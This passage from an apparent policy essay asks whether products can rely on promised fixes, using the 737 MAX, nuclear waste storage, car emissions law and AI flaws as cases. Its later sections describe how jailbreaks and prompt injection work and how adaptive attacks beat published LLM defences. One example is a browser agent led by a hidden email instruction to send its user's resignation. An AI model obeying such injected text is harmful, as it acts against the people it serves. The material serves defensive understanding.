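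The most serious criticism was that TARAM gave a single number for each risk, with no range to show how uncertain it was. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian how such numbers could arise. For a different analysis, he once needed the chance that pilots would respond wrongly to a failure, so he asked several FAA pilots. Their estimates varied hugely, and he settled on an average of 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

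Ignoring uncertainty can also make the estimate too low. Suppose the engineers had been 90% confident that one crew in 100 would fail, but had seen a 10% chance that half of all crews would. The average chance of failure is then

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

That is nearly six times the best guess. In the rough calculation for the MAX, it raises the expected deaths before July from 4 to about 24, and 300 aircraft would have reached the guideline of 3 in a month. Someone who thought the FAA's assumption was very probably right could still have concluded that the MAX should not wait until July for its repair.

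The committee made 13 recommendations, including that the FAA measure how crews perform in a wide range of conditions, train more experts, and have outsiders review the analysis of serious incidents. It also thought it critical that the head of the FAA and senior staff see and understand the results for any flaw with significant consequences, because only the head can ground an aircraft.

The 2025 draft partly answers the criticism about uncertainty. The FAA now recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain, and it lists human reliability among the inputs to vary. But it still asks for a single best estimate of the risk, and tells engineers not to make that estimate deliberately pessimistic, since exaggerating one danger could take staff away from a worse one. This is sensible for ranking hundreds of flaws but less so for deciding how long passengers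 should fly with one of them, because an engineer's most likely value for pilot error can be far below the average of the values she thinks possible.

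## Can a licence rest on a solution that does not exist yet?

When the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, Boeing was already writing the new software. American nuclear regulators went further and licensed reactors with no permanent disposal site for their waste. They expected the federal government to build a repository, a set of tunnels deep underground where the waste could stay for thousands of years. Opponents first challenged that expectation in court nearly fifty years ago, and there is still no open repository for power-plant waste.

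Fuel rods wear out after four to six years in a reactor. By then they are so radioactive that they could kill someone standing next to them within minutes. Operators cool them in deep pools of water for at least five years and can then move them to dry casks, large containers of steel and concrete. The pools and casks are interim measures until the promised fix, a permanent repository, is available.

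### Two full pools

Most early American nuclear plants had small pools for spent fuel, because their designers expected to ship it away as soon as it had cooled. Some would go to permanent disposal and some to reprocessing, which recovers usable uranium and plutonium. But nobody had built a disposal site, and in 1977 President Carter suspended commercial reprocessing because plutonium can be made into weapons.

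*Minnesota v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), an appeals court ruling published in Environmental Law Reporter, concerned two nuclear plants that were running out of room to store fuel. Vermont Yankee would have had to close in August 1978 unless it could store 2,000 fuel assemblies in a pool meant for 600. The operator of Prairie Island, in Minnesota, wanted to increase its storage from 198 assemblies to 687. Both operators planned to pack the fuel more tightly in their existing pools.

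The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, approved both plans. Its staff had checked that the tighter packing was safe but had not examined what would happen if the fuel was still there when the plants' licences expired in 2007–09. An NRC appeal board agreed that approval required a reasonable probability of a solution by then. Its evidence was a 1977 policy statement in which the Commission had expressed "reasonable confidence" that safe disposal would become available in due course. The Commission had held no hearing to test that claim.

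The judges wanted more than a policy statement, so they told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09 and, if not, whether the fuel could stay safely at the plants after that. They left the enlarged pools in use because suspending the approvals would in effect have shut the plants. In a footnote, they quoted Judge Edward Tamm, who had written in 1976 that environmental law forbids "glibly assuring critics that technological advancement can be counted upon to save us". The NRC told one critic that the court had not meant to halt licensing, and it continued licensing.

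### The moving date

In its 1984 Waste Confidence Decision, the NRC found reasonable assurance that a repository was technically feasible, that at least one would open by 2007–09, and that spent fuel could stay safely at a plant for at least 30 years after the plant's licence expired. It acknowledged that the decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years, but it completed the reviews at intervals of six, nine and eleven years.

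Under the rule that went with the decision, the NRC also didn't have to examine in later licensing cases what would happen to a plant's fuel after the licence expired. A neighbour who doubted that a repository would open therefore couldn't normally raise that doubt when the plant applied for a licence.

NRC's *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014) gives the history of the predictions.

| Decision | When a repository would open | How long fuel could stay after the licence expired |
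|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 2007–09 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 1999 | No change | No change |
| 2010 | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | Three scenarios, one with no repository | 60 years, 160 years or indefinitely |

Between 1984 and 1990, the repository's expected opening moved back by at least 16 years. The Department of Energy applied in 2008 to build it at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, then withdrew the application in 2010 after a change of president. That December, the NRC replaced the date with "when necessary". Outsiders had been able to lower their confidence each time the government missed a date, as the hospitals could with the maker of the recipe tool, but they couldn't do that once the forecast had no date.

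### What if the repository never comes?

Four states, the Prairie Island Indian Community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision under the National Environmental Policy Act. That law requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, but not to choose the best option. An appeals court struck the decision down in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Sentelle (2012) wrote for the court that the NRC "apparently has no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository". An agency has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, unless the chance is effectively zero. The NRC had claimed only "reasonable assurance" of a repository, so it also had to study what would happen without one.

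The NRC's mistake was to estimate p, the chance that the fix would arrive, without working out another term in the expected-harm formula, the harm if the fix did not arrive. A 90% chance of a repository is reassuring if the fuel would be nearly harmless without one, but not if the fuel could cause a disaster.

The court found similar gaps in the case for interim storage. The NRC had estimated the chance of a fire in a fuel pool but not the damage a fire would do. It had also argued that future leaks would be harmless because past leaks had been, without ruling out that the past leaks were harmless only by luck. NASA's managers had reasoned similarly about the shuttle's O-rings. The NRC then pointed to improvements it had made or was still making to the pools, but Sentelle replied that these were "thus far untested", so the court couldn't rely on them.

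Two months later, the NRC stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rule, but it kept reviewing applications. It lifted the suspension two years later, when it approved a new rule (NRC, 2014).

For the new rule, the NRC dropped its findings of confidence and studied storage for 60 years, for 160 years and indefinitely. It thought indefinite storage unlikely, but rated nearly all the effects of such storage at reactor sites as small, except for possible damage to historic sites and a moderate amount of ordinary solid waste. Like a sound safety case, this analysis does not depend on the promised fix.

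The NRC's analysis still assumed that somebody would guard the fuel permanently and replace the casks about once a century. States and environmental groups sued again and lost in the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2016). The NRC had admitted that the loss of those controls would be "catastrophic" but called it "remote", and the judges accepted this as reasonable. They were deciding only whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily, and they told opponents of the policy to take their concerns to Congress.

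A promise to replace casks is more believable than a promise to open a repository, because engineers already know how to make casks. But over 10,000 years it means about a hundred replacements. If each had a 99% chance of happening on time, the chance that all of them would is about 37%. At 99.9% each, it is about 90%. (These percentages are invented, and a late replacement need not cause a disaster.)

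In 1990 the NRC set the first quarter of this century as the deadline for a repository, and that period ended without one. Attorneys general from 14 states and a Texas county note that spent fuel is still at the former Connecticut Yankee plant, although its owners have finished dismantling the reactor (Attorneys General, 2026). In February 2026 the NRC dropped a rule on security at Yucca Mountain that it had proposed in 2007 (American Nuclear Society, *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel*, 2026). It has continued to license reactors, and in April it renewed the licences of both reactors at Diablo Canyon in California, to 2044 and 2045. Its *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for Licensing of New Nuclear Reactors* (2026), published the same month, sets out general findings that the NRC can reuse to license new reactors faster.

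The environmental law that opponents used in 2012 may also become less useful to them. In July 2026, the NRC's *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act* proposed studying only the effects the agency has the legal power to act on, which are mainly radiological. It cited presidential orders, changes to the law and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling. The NRC would presumably still study the effects of stored fuel, since radiation is its main responsibility. But the Attorneys General objected that the NRC's own analysis lists lost information and lower public confidence among the drawbacks of the change.

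### California's opposite rule

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants until the state's energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the law, arguing that only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had defended it on economic grounds. Without a disposal method, nobody could predict what the waste would cost, and a plant might have to close when its storage filled up, as Vermont Yankee nearly had. The Court did not decide whether it was safe to license reactors without a repository, and it said a state could not ban them for safety reasons. Relying on a promised fix can therefore be a financial risk for a buyer even when a regulator thinks the product is safe.

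The ban covered only new plants. Builders had already started on Diablo Canyon, which opened in 1985, and in 2022 the legislature voted to keep it running past its planned closure while leaving the ban in place. There was a reason to treat the old reactor differently, even though it adds to the waste just as a new one would. Closing it would have removed about 9% of the electricity California generates, whereas a state that refuses a new plant can still build it later.

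### The case for licensing anyway

The best argument for licensing the reactors is that interim storage of spent fuel has worked well. The NRC reports no harmful release from dry casks since American plants began using them in 1986. Some pools have leaked and contaminated groundwater, though the NRC found the near-term health effects negligible.

The alternatives to nuclear power were often worse. If every state had adopted California's rule in the 1970s, utilities would probably have burned more coal, which kills people every year through air pollution. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million such deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009, assuming fossil fuels would have replaced it. Even if the true number is a tenth of that, it is hard to argue that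 stored fuel did comparable harm over the same period.

A different appeals court found in 1978 that Congress had known there was no disposal method and had let licensing continue.

These are good arguments, but none of them depends on a repository opening by a particular date. The NRC could have argued in 1984 that storage was safe enough and that the electricity was worth the risk, and then studied how long storage could last. By predicting a repository instead, it put off that study for 30 years. The prediction also made it easier to overlook the people who would have to guard the fuel long after others had used the electricity.

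### Deadlines that force a fix

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 took the opposite approach and set a deadline for the future fix. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. No carmaker had a production car that could meet those limits, and selling a car that failed them could bring a fine of up to $10,000. Lawyers call this kind of rule "technology-forcing".

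A carmaker could ask for one extra year, but it had to show that it had tried in good faith, that the technology wasn't available and that a delay was essential to the public interest or public health. The National Academy of Sciences also studied the technology, and the government could not grant the extra year if the evidence showed that carmakers could meet the limits. William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), refused the extra year in May 1972. The truck maker International Harvester and the three largest American carmakers sued him.

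Judge Harold Leventhal, who later wrote the Minnesota ruling on fuel pools, wrote the court's opinion in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* in February 1973. No test car had stayed within the 1975 emissions limits for the required 50,000 miles. The EPA had adjusted the test results and predicted that production cars would pass, but Leventhal found that the agency had not shown that its method was reliable. He also compared the harm each mistake could do. Granting an unnecessary one-year delay would mean somewhat dirtier air, but wrongly refusing a delay could halt production and put many people out of work. The court told the EPA to reconsider.

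In both cases, Leventhal refused to accept an agency's poorly supported forecast that a technology would arrive. The NRC's forecast had helped the industry and the EPA's had hurt it, so he was objecting to the weak evidence and not to strict regulation.

Ruckelshaus granted the extra year in April 1973, but he set interim limits at about half of what 1974 cars could emit, with stricter ones in California. Carmakers met them by fitting catalytic converters to most of their 1975 models, so the main device arrived in time for the original deadline. The EPA and Congress then postponed the full limits several more times, once because the EPA feared that the converters would give off sulphuric acid. The original limit for hydrocarbons took effect in 1980, five years late, and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981, six years late. Congress loosened the limit for nitrogen oxides.

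The carmakers had a strong reason to find a fix, because they could do the work themselves and would lose sales if they failed. The nuclear plants kept running whether or not a repository opened, and the NRC had no power to build one. A deadline alone would not have changed that. The government was legally required to start collecting spent fuel from the plants by 31 January 1998. It missed that deadline and has since paid the plants' owners more than $10 billion in damages, but taxpayers funded the payments, not the politicians who couldn't agree on a site.

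Deadlines don't work for every flaw. Chemists already knew how to clean exhaust with a catalyst in 1970, so carmakers mainly had to make the catalyst durable and affordable, and oil companies had to supply unleaded petrol. In 1990 California required electric cars to make up 2% of large carmakers' sales in the state by 1998, but it dropped that target in 1996 because the batteries weren't good enough. When nobody knows how to fix a flaw, a deadline works only if the authorities are prepared to take the product off the market when the date arrives. Leventhal's court was reluctant to risk that with cars, and again with the two nuclear plants.

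The Clean Air Act also left older cars on the road, so it did little at first for people already breathing their exhaust.

### Can a maker plead a future remedy?

Product liability law decides who pays for an injury after it has happened. In some cases the maker does not have to pay, because nobody knew how to make the product safe or because nobody could have found the defect.

The American version of this excuse comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers that publishes influential summaries of US law. In a 1965 comment, it described "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody yet knows how to make safe for their ordinary use. Its main example was the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a disease that nearly always kills. The maker of such a product is not strictly liable if it prepares the product properly and gives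 adequate warnings. Courts have applied the doctrine mostly to medicines, and many require the maker to show that the benefits justify the risk.

The excuse depends on what was possible when the maker sold the product. A vaccine maker can argue that no safer vaccine existed, but adding that one will exist in two years doesn't help its case. The maker of the recipe tool would struggle to make even the first argument. It might show that nobody knows how to stop a language model from inventing ingredients, but a patient could answer that the maker could have limited the tool to tested recipes.

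Federal courts don't let victims use a fix made after the injury as proof that the product was defective, partly because makers might otherwise hesitate to fix their products.

Under a 1985 European directive, a maker can avoid liability for a defect by proving that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal it when the maker put the product into circulation. This defence doesn't cover a defect that people know about but can't yet repair.

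In 2001, an English court had to decide in *A v National Blood Authority* whether a supplier was liable for a known risk that it could not yet detect in individual products. The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period no test could identify the infected bags. The claimants won because the court ruled that a supplier cannot plead that a defect was undiscoverable once the risk is known, even if nobody can tell which bags are dangerous. This put the cost of the unsolved problem on the supplier instead of the patients. The ruling is harsh on a blood service that had no better blood to offer, and later English judges have given more weight to whether a maker could have avoided the harm when deciding whether a product is defective.

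An EU directive adopted in 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. Under the old directive, a maker could generally avoid liability if the defect arose after the product went on sale. The new directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing update needed to keep the product safe, while the product is still under the maker's control. When a maker argues that a defect was undiscoverable, courts will consider what could have been discovered during the whole time the maker kept control, not just on the day of sale.

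Suppose the maker of the recipe tool sells it in January and keeps control through online updates. In June, researchers discover a flaw, and the maker promises a corrected version for December. In September, a patient has an allergic reaction caused by the flaw. Under the old directive, the maker could defend itself by showing that nobody could have found the flaw in January. Under the new one, that defence fails because the flaw was discoverable by June, and promising an update doesn't restore it. The patient still has to show that the tool was defective and caused the reaction, although courts can presume some of this when the technology makes proof too difficult.

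The directive also gives makers some protection. A product isn't defective merely because a better version comes out later, so the December update would not prove the patient's case. The directive doesn't oblige a maker to issue updates, although the maker may have to pay for harm caused by the lack of one. If the maker supplies the update and the hospital never installs it, the maker should not be liable for failing to provide it.

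## Which AI flaws has later work fixed, and which has it not?

American carmakers had catalytic converters ready for their original deadline, but the country's nuclear plants still have no repository for their spent fuel. Promised fixes for AI have a much shorter history, but enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the predictions with later measurements. The results vary a great deal by flaw.

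### Two flaws that later work fixed

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' programs for judging from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. In the 2017 test, the programs misjudged at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft announced a large improvement in June 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the audit in August 2018 and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. The rate for Face++, a Chinese program, had fallen from 34.5% to 4.1%, while IBM's had only halved, to 17%. Amazon's program, which the first audit had left out, misjudged 31% of darker-skinned women, so publishing the errors seems to have prompted the other companies' repairs.

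The other flaw, miscounting letters, is less serious. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials, it answered "two" or "three". DeepSeek's R1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, counts letters reliably.

Both flaws were gaps in skill. Testers could count the errors, and nobody was trying to bring them back. This suggests that later work tends to fix plain gaps in skill, but tends to fail when an adversary adapts to each repair or when testers can't easily tell whether a repair has worked. False statements are a harder test of that idea because they are only partly due to a lack of knowledge.

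### Did false statements disappear on schedule?

In June 2023, the month Altman answered Bagler, Mustafa Suleyman, who was then running the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz recounts in *AI gets accurate* that the AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet Suleyman $25,000. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time. By that standard, a recipe tool that got one recipe in five wrong would count as fixed, so a promise of a fix should specify an error rate as well as a date.

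Crovitz, who helps run a company that rates news sources, expected models to begin to stop making things up in 2024. He reasoned that AI companies have every incentive to fix the problem because they sell to businesses and governments that insist on accuracy. In April 2024, Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* reported a similar forecast by a former Google researcher.

All these dates have passed. In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, wrote that hallucinations were still present in the latest models "despite significant progress". Altman's forecast is hard to judge. He expected the problem to be much improved by mid-2025, which is vague enough to count as true, but he also told Bagler's audience that people would no longer be talking about it, and they were still talking about it.

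Suleyman became more cautious. After moving to Microsoft, he said AI would need two more generations of models to work consistently, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed for reliable AI*. In *Agents of action*, he expected "enormous progress" on hallucinations in 2025 but still called them a critical blocker to wide adoption.

### Why models guess

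Kalai and colleagues explain why the incentives that Crovitz described were not enough. A language model first learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts in it, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern, so the model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that even if everything in the training text is true, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of telling valid statements from invalid ones.

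Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a birthday. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so developers who compete for high scores end up with models that guess. If a wrong answer cost a point, guessing would earn

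0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4

and the model would do better to decline. Under that scoring, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%.

They propose changing how the main benchmarks are scored. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would be enough, because developers would still compete on the tests that reward guessing.

Their account also narrows Emily Bender's claim that hallucination can't be fixed. No model can know every birthday, but it can decline to give one it doesn't know. A model that always declined would make no false statements but would be useless, so a fix's value depends on how many good answers people lose as well as how many bad ones they avoid.

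### Error rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises wrong answers in this way. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer does not affect the score. The best net score was 33 in April 2026 and, as Artificial Analysis later reported, 44 in September. It reached 54 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), an October revision that removed questions that were too easy for the leading models.

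In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of the questions right and had a net score of 20, so it must have got 37% wrong. It declined or gave a partial answer only 6% of the time. On the October version, the scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it got about 59% right and only about 5% wrong. It gave only slightly more right answers than GPT-5.5, but it declined far more often instead of answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues wanted better scoring to bring about this improvement, although these figures can't show that the scoring caused it. Other developers have made different choices. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, but also got 22% wrong.

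Gemini 4 Argon's "hallucination rate" of 4% on the Artificial Analysis benchmark is easy to misread. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right, so a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In September the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

So by October 2026 at least one model was well within Suleyman's 20% on short factual questions. Longer conversations are harder for models. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany tested models on law, medicine, research and programming, with two follow-up questions after each of 950 opening questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model they tested, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it. Among OpenAI's models, the rate without search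 fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. These results are from early 2026, so newer models may do better.

On that test's research questions, web search removed a larger share of the errors that are easier to check. It cut the share of Opus 4.5's citations that failed the researchers' check for a real source from 38.6% to 7%. The share of claims that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Checking whether an article exists takes seconds, but checking whether it supports a claim requires reading it.

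Chatbots are also unevenly reliable in ordinary use. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. They were usually right and resisted well-known falsehoods, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. But their wrong answers sounded as confident as their right ones. On 15 September, for example, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, two months after Andy Burnham had replaced him. That month, Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly 57% of the time.

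Bagler's recipes remain among the hardest cases. A benchmark can check a model's answer about a birthday against the real date, but a newly invented biryani has no correct version to compare it with, so someone has to cook and taste it. The hospital can't infer from a net score of 54 that its tool now adds fewer stray ingredients, and would have to test the new version on its own recipes.

### Ten years of broken defences

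Someone can make an image classifier label a bus as an ostrich by changing the photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have studied this flaw since about 2013 and published many defences against it, but other researchers have broken most of the defences they tested.

In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. The next year, they and Anish Athalye examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more, though their inventors had tried to test them against attacks designed to defeat them.

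Training the program on altered images has been the most durable method, and it has made real progress. On a standard set of small photographs, the share that a program still labels correctly under attack rose from about 45% in 2018 to about 74% in a 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The 74% figure covers only attacks that keep their changes to the image below a fixed size, and after a decade of work an attacker could still fool the best program on about a quarter of the photographs.

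*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in twelve defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something its maker forbids, and others to stop prompt injection through hidden instructions. The inventors of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the attacks in this study succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

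Many of the original tests had used a fixed list of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used a program that repeatedly tested an attack and revised it based on the model's response. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. One of the defences marks outside text as untrusted, and another repeats the user's request after that text. As few as 1% of the attacks on a standard list got past these two defences, but more than 95% of the adaptive program's attacks did. The human competitors found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

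Anyone using the expected-harm formula could badly overestimate e, the share of harm that a fix removes. A buyer who relied on the inventors' tests would set e close to 1, but it could be close to zero against a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. A casual attacker might give up sooner, so these defences may be worth having as one layer among several, but they don't justify a claim that the flaw is fixed.

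### Why prompt injection is hard to repair

Security researchers named prompt injection in 2022. It resembles an older flaw called SQL injection, which let people attack websites by typing database commands into a form field, such as one for a name. A badly written site would combine the visitor's text with its own command, and the database would run both.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by setting the command first and passing the visitor's text to the database separately, as a value. The database then never runs that text, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C calls SQL injection rare on websites today. But the fix spread slowly. Attackers had known of the flaw since the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010 because so many companies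 had built websites without the protection.

A language model has no separate place to put the value. It receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and any web page or email it is reading as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. If the recipe tool reads a web page that contains an instruction, the model receives it in the same form as the hospital's own instructions. Developers can train a model to give the hospital's instructions priority, but this only makes the model less likely to obey the page. StruQ, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, was an attempt to imitate the database repair by training a model to follow instructions only from a marked part of its input.

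David C concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can eliminate SQL injection. Later that month, OpenAI came to much the same view about its own browser. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the problem to online scams and calls it "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'". In Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), experts describe the risk as "a feature not a bug".

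Opinion had not changed much six months later. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that the OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel called it an unsolved architectural problem at a London conference in June 2026. Fogel works for an AI security company, which stands to gain from such warnings, and his talk was not an official OWASP finding. But OpenAI agrees with him, even though it has reason to prefer the opposite conclusion.

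A repair may still be possible. David C's argument is about how current models work, and someone may build one that keeps instructions and data apart, but this is still a research hope with no expected date.

### How often do attacks succeed?

Developers have made models harder to attack. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published results from a demanding prompt injection test. Attackers succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about a third of the time with ten, and 63% of the time with a hundred.

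If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would almost always succeed, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is more than 99%. The measured success rate over a hundred attempts is lower, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. The 5% figure still offers a hospital little reassurance, because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails.

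Successful injections have also become more harmful. When chatbots could only write text, an injected instruction produced a bad answer. OpenAI's browser can read a user's email, fill in forms and send messages. In one of the company's tests, a user asked it to write an out-of-office reply, but a hidden instruction in another email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.

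OpenAI found that attack with an AI system it had trained to look for such attacks, which is a small example of automated safety research. The system proposes an attack, runs it against a simulated copy of the browser and studies the result before trying again. OpenAI then trains the browser's model to resist the attacks the system finds. Because OpenAI can see the model's internal reasoning and outsiders can't, it hopes to find new kinds of attack before criminals do.

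### Limits on what an agent can do

If a model can't be relied on to ignore hidden instructions, designers can limit the damage obeying them would cause. David C recommends ordinary software controls that work regardless of what the model does. One rule is that when a model reads something from a stranger, it should have only the permissions the stranger would have. A hospital wouldn't let an unknown supplier edit patients' allergy records, so it shouldn't let the recipe tool edit them while the tool is reading that supplier's emails.

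An AI agent can leak secrets if it has access to private data, reads material from strangers and can send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The hospital's tool would have all three abilities if it read patients' records, searched the web for recipes and emailed suppliers. Removing any one of them blocks the obvious route for a leak. Meta's "rule of two" therefore allows an agent at most two of the three unless a person approves its actions.

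Fogel considers these rules useful but incomplete, and he points to research in which attacks worked when the agent had only two of the abilities. In the hospital, an agent that can't send anything out can't leak a record, but it could still follow a hidden instruction to delete one. He also describes attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission for everything the attack needed.

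Stronger designs exist, such as CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues from Google and ETH Zürich published in 2025. CaMeL plans its actions from the user's request alone, before it looks at any outside material. A second model reads that material but cannot act, and ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and blocks it from going where it shouldn't. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with a guarantee against the kinds of attack it covers, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That loss is modest for most office work, but it would be bigger for a task such as "read this email and do what it asks", where the user wants the agent to follow a stranger's instructions.

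OpenAI asks users to do some of this themselves by keeping the browser logged out of accounts that a task doesn't need, giving it narrow instructions, and checking carefully when it asks for confirmation before sending an email or buying something. These are sensible interim measures, but a person who approves fifty such requests a day may stop reading them. The FAA's emergency directive for the 737 MAX relied on people in a similar way.

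### What does waiting mean when the makers expect no fix?

A hospital told to wait for a fix for prompt injection should ask which fix is meant, because nobody is promising a complete one. In the expected-harm formula, p for a complete fix is close to zero over any period a hospital can plan for, so the prospect of one should hardly lower the estimate of harm.

OpenAI does promise a continuing series of smaller repairs, which can help a lot. As an invented example, suppose attackers succeed against the hospitals' tool ten times a month. Each patch reduces that to once a month, but after two months attackers find a way round it and the rate returns to ten. Patching every three months would mean 1 + 1 + 10 = 12 successful attacks per cycle, or 48 a year, compared with 120 without patches. Patching every two months would reduce the yearly total to 12, while patching every six months would reduce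 it only to 84. The benefit depends on how quickly the maker responds compared with how quickly attackers adapt, and a buyer can ask for evidence of both.

But the series of patches has no end, so the wait for the fix doesn't either. The hospital's interim safeguards become permanent, and it should choose them on that basis. Having the dietitian approve every message the tool sends may be bearable for six months but not for ten years, in which case a tool that can't send messages is the better choice. The NRC had to make the same change when it stopped predicting a date for the repository and studied storing fuel indefinitely.

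David C's conclusion is very close to the permission reading of the critic's argument. He writes that if a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after sensible precautions, it "may not be a good use case" for a language model. A tool that can only summarise public web pages passes his test today, but an agent with access to a hospital's pharmacy might never pass it. A temporary halt, like the pauses that AI developers announced in 2026, wouldn't resolve the matter if restarting required a complete fix.

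Companies live with fraud and email scams, which nobody has eliminated, and OpenAI's comparison with scams implies that they can use an imperfect agent on the same grounds. That is a fair defence, but it rests on present benefits and a tolerable remaining risk, so it would be just as good if no improvement ever came. David C worries that companies are now adding language models to most of their software without designing for the flaw, as they once did with databases, and that a similar wave of break-ins may follow.

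### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, who study science policy, tried to explain in *Nature* in 2008 why research solves some problems but makes little progress on others. According to ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*, they wanted to help governments decide where technology is worth the investment. Their main comparison, which Hill discusses in *Three rules for technological fixes*, is between vaccinating children and teaching them to read. Both have been studied extensively, but research has helped vaccination far more.

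One of their rules is that the technology itself should contain most of what links the cause to the cure. A vaccine protects a child as well in a badly run clinic as in a good one, but how well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home. Another rule is that there must be clear criteria for success that few would dispute. Doctors can count cases of measles, whereas educators disagree about what good reading is. The last rule is that research helps most when it improves a standard technique that already works, which vaccine researchers had and reading researchers didn't.

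Sarewitz and Nelson had social problems in mind, but their rules fit software faults quite well. The ratings in this table are judgements made after the results were known, and Sarewitz and Nelson did not make them.

| Flaw | Promise or claim | Later measurement | Works by itself | Clear success | Working technique to improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudged faces | Microsoft announces a large improvement, June 2018 | 20.8% wrong in 2017, 1.5% in August 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
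| SQL injection | Separating commands from data stops it | Rare by 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False answers to short questions | "Largely eliminated by 2025" | About 5% wrong for the model with the best net score, October 2026 | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| False claims in long answers | The same forecast | About 30% with web search, early 2026 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Altered images | Many published defences | About 74% correct under attack, 2024 | Partly | Only against known attacks | Partly |
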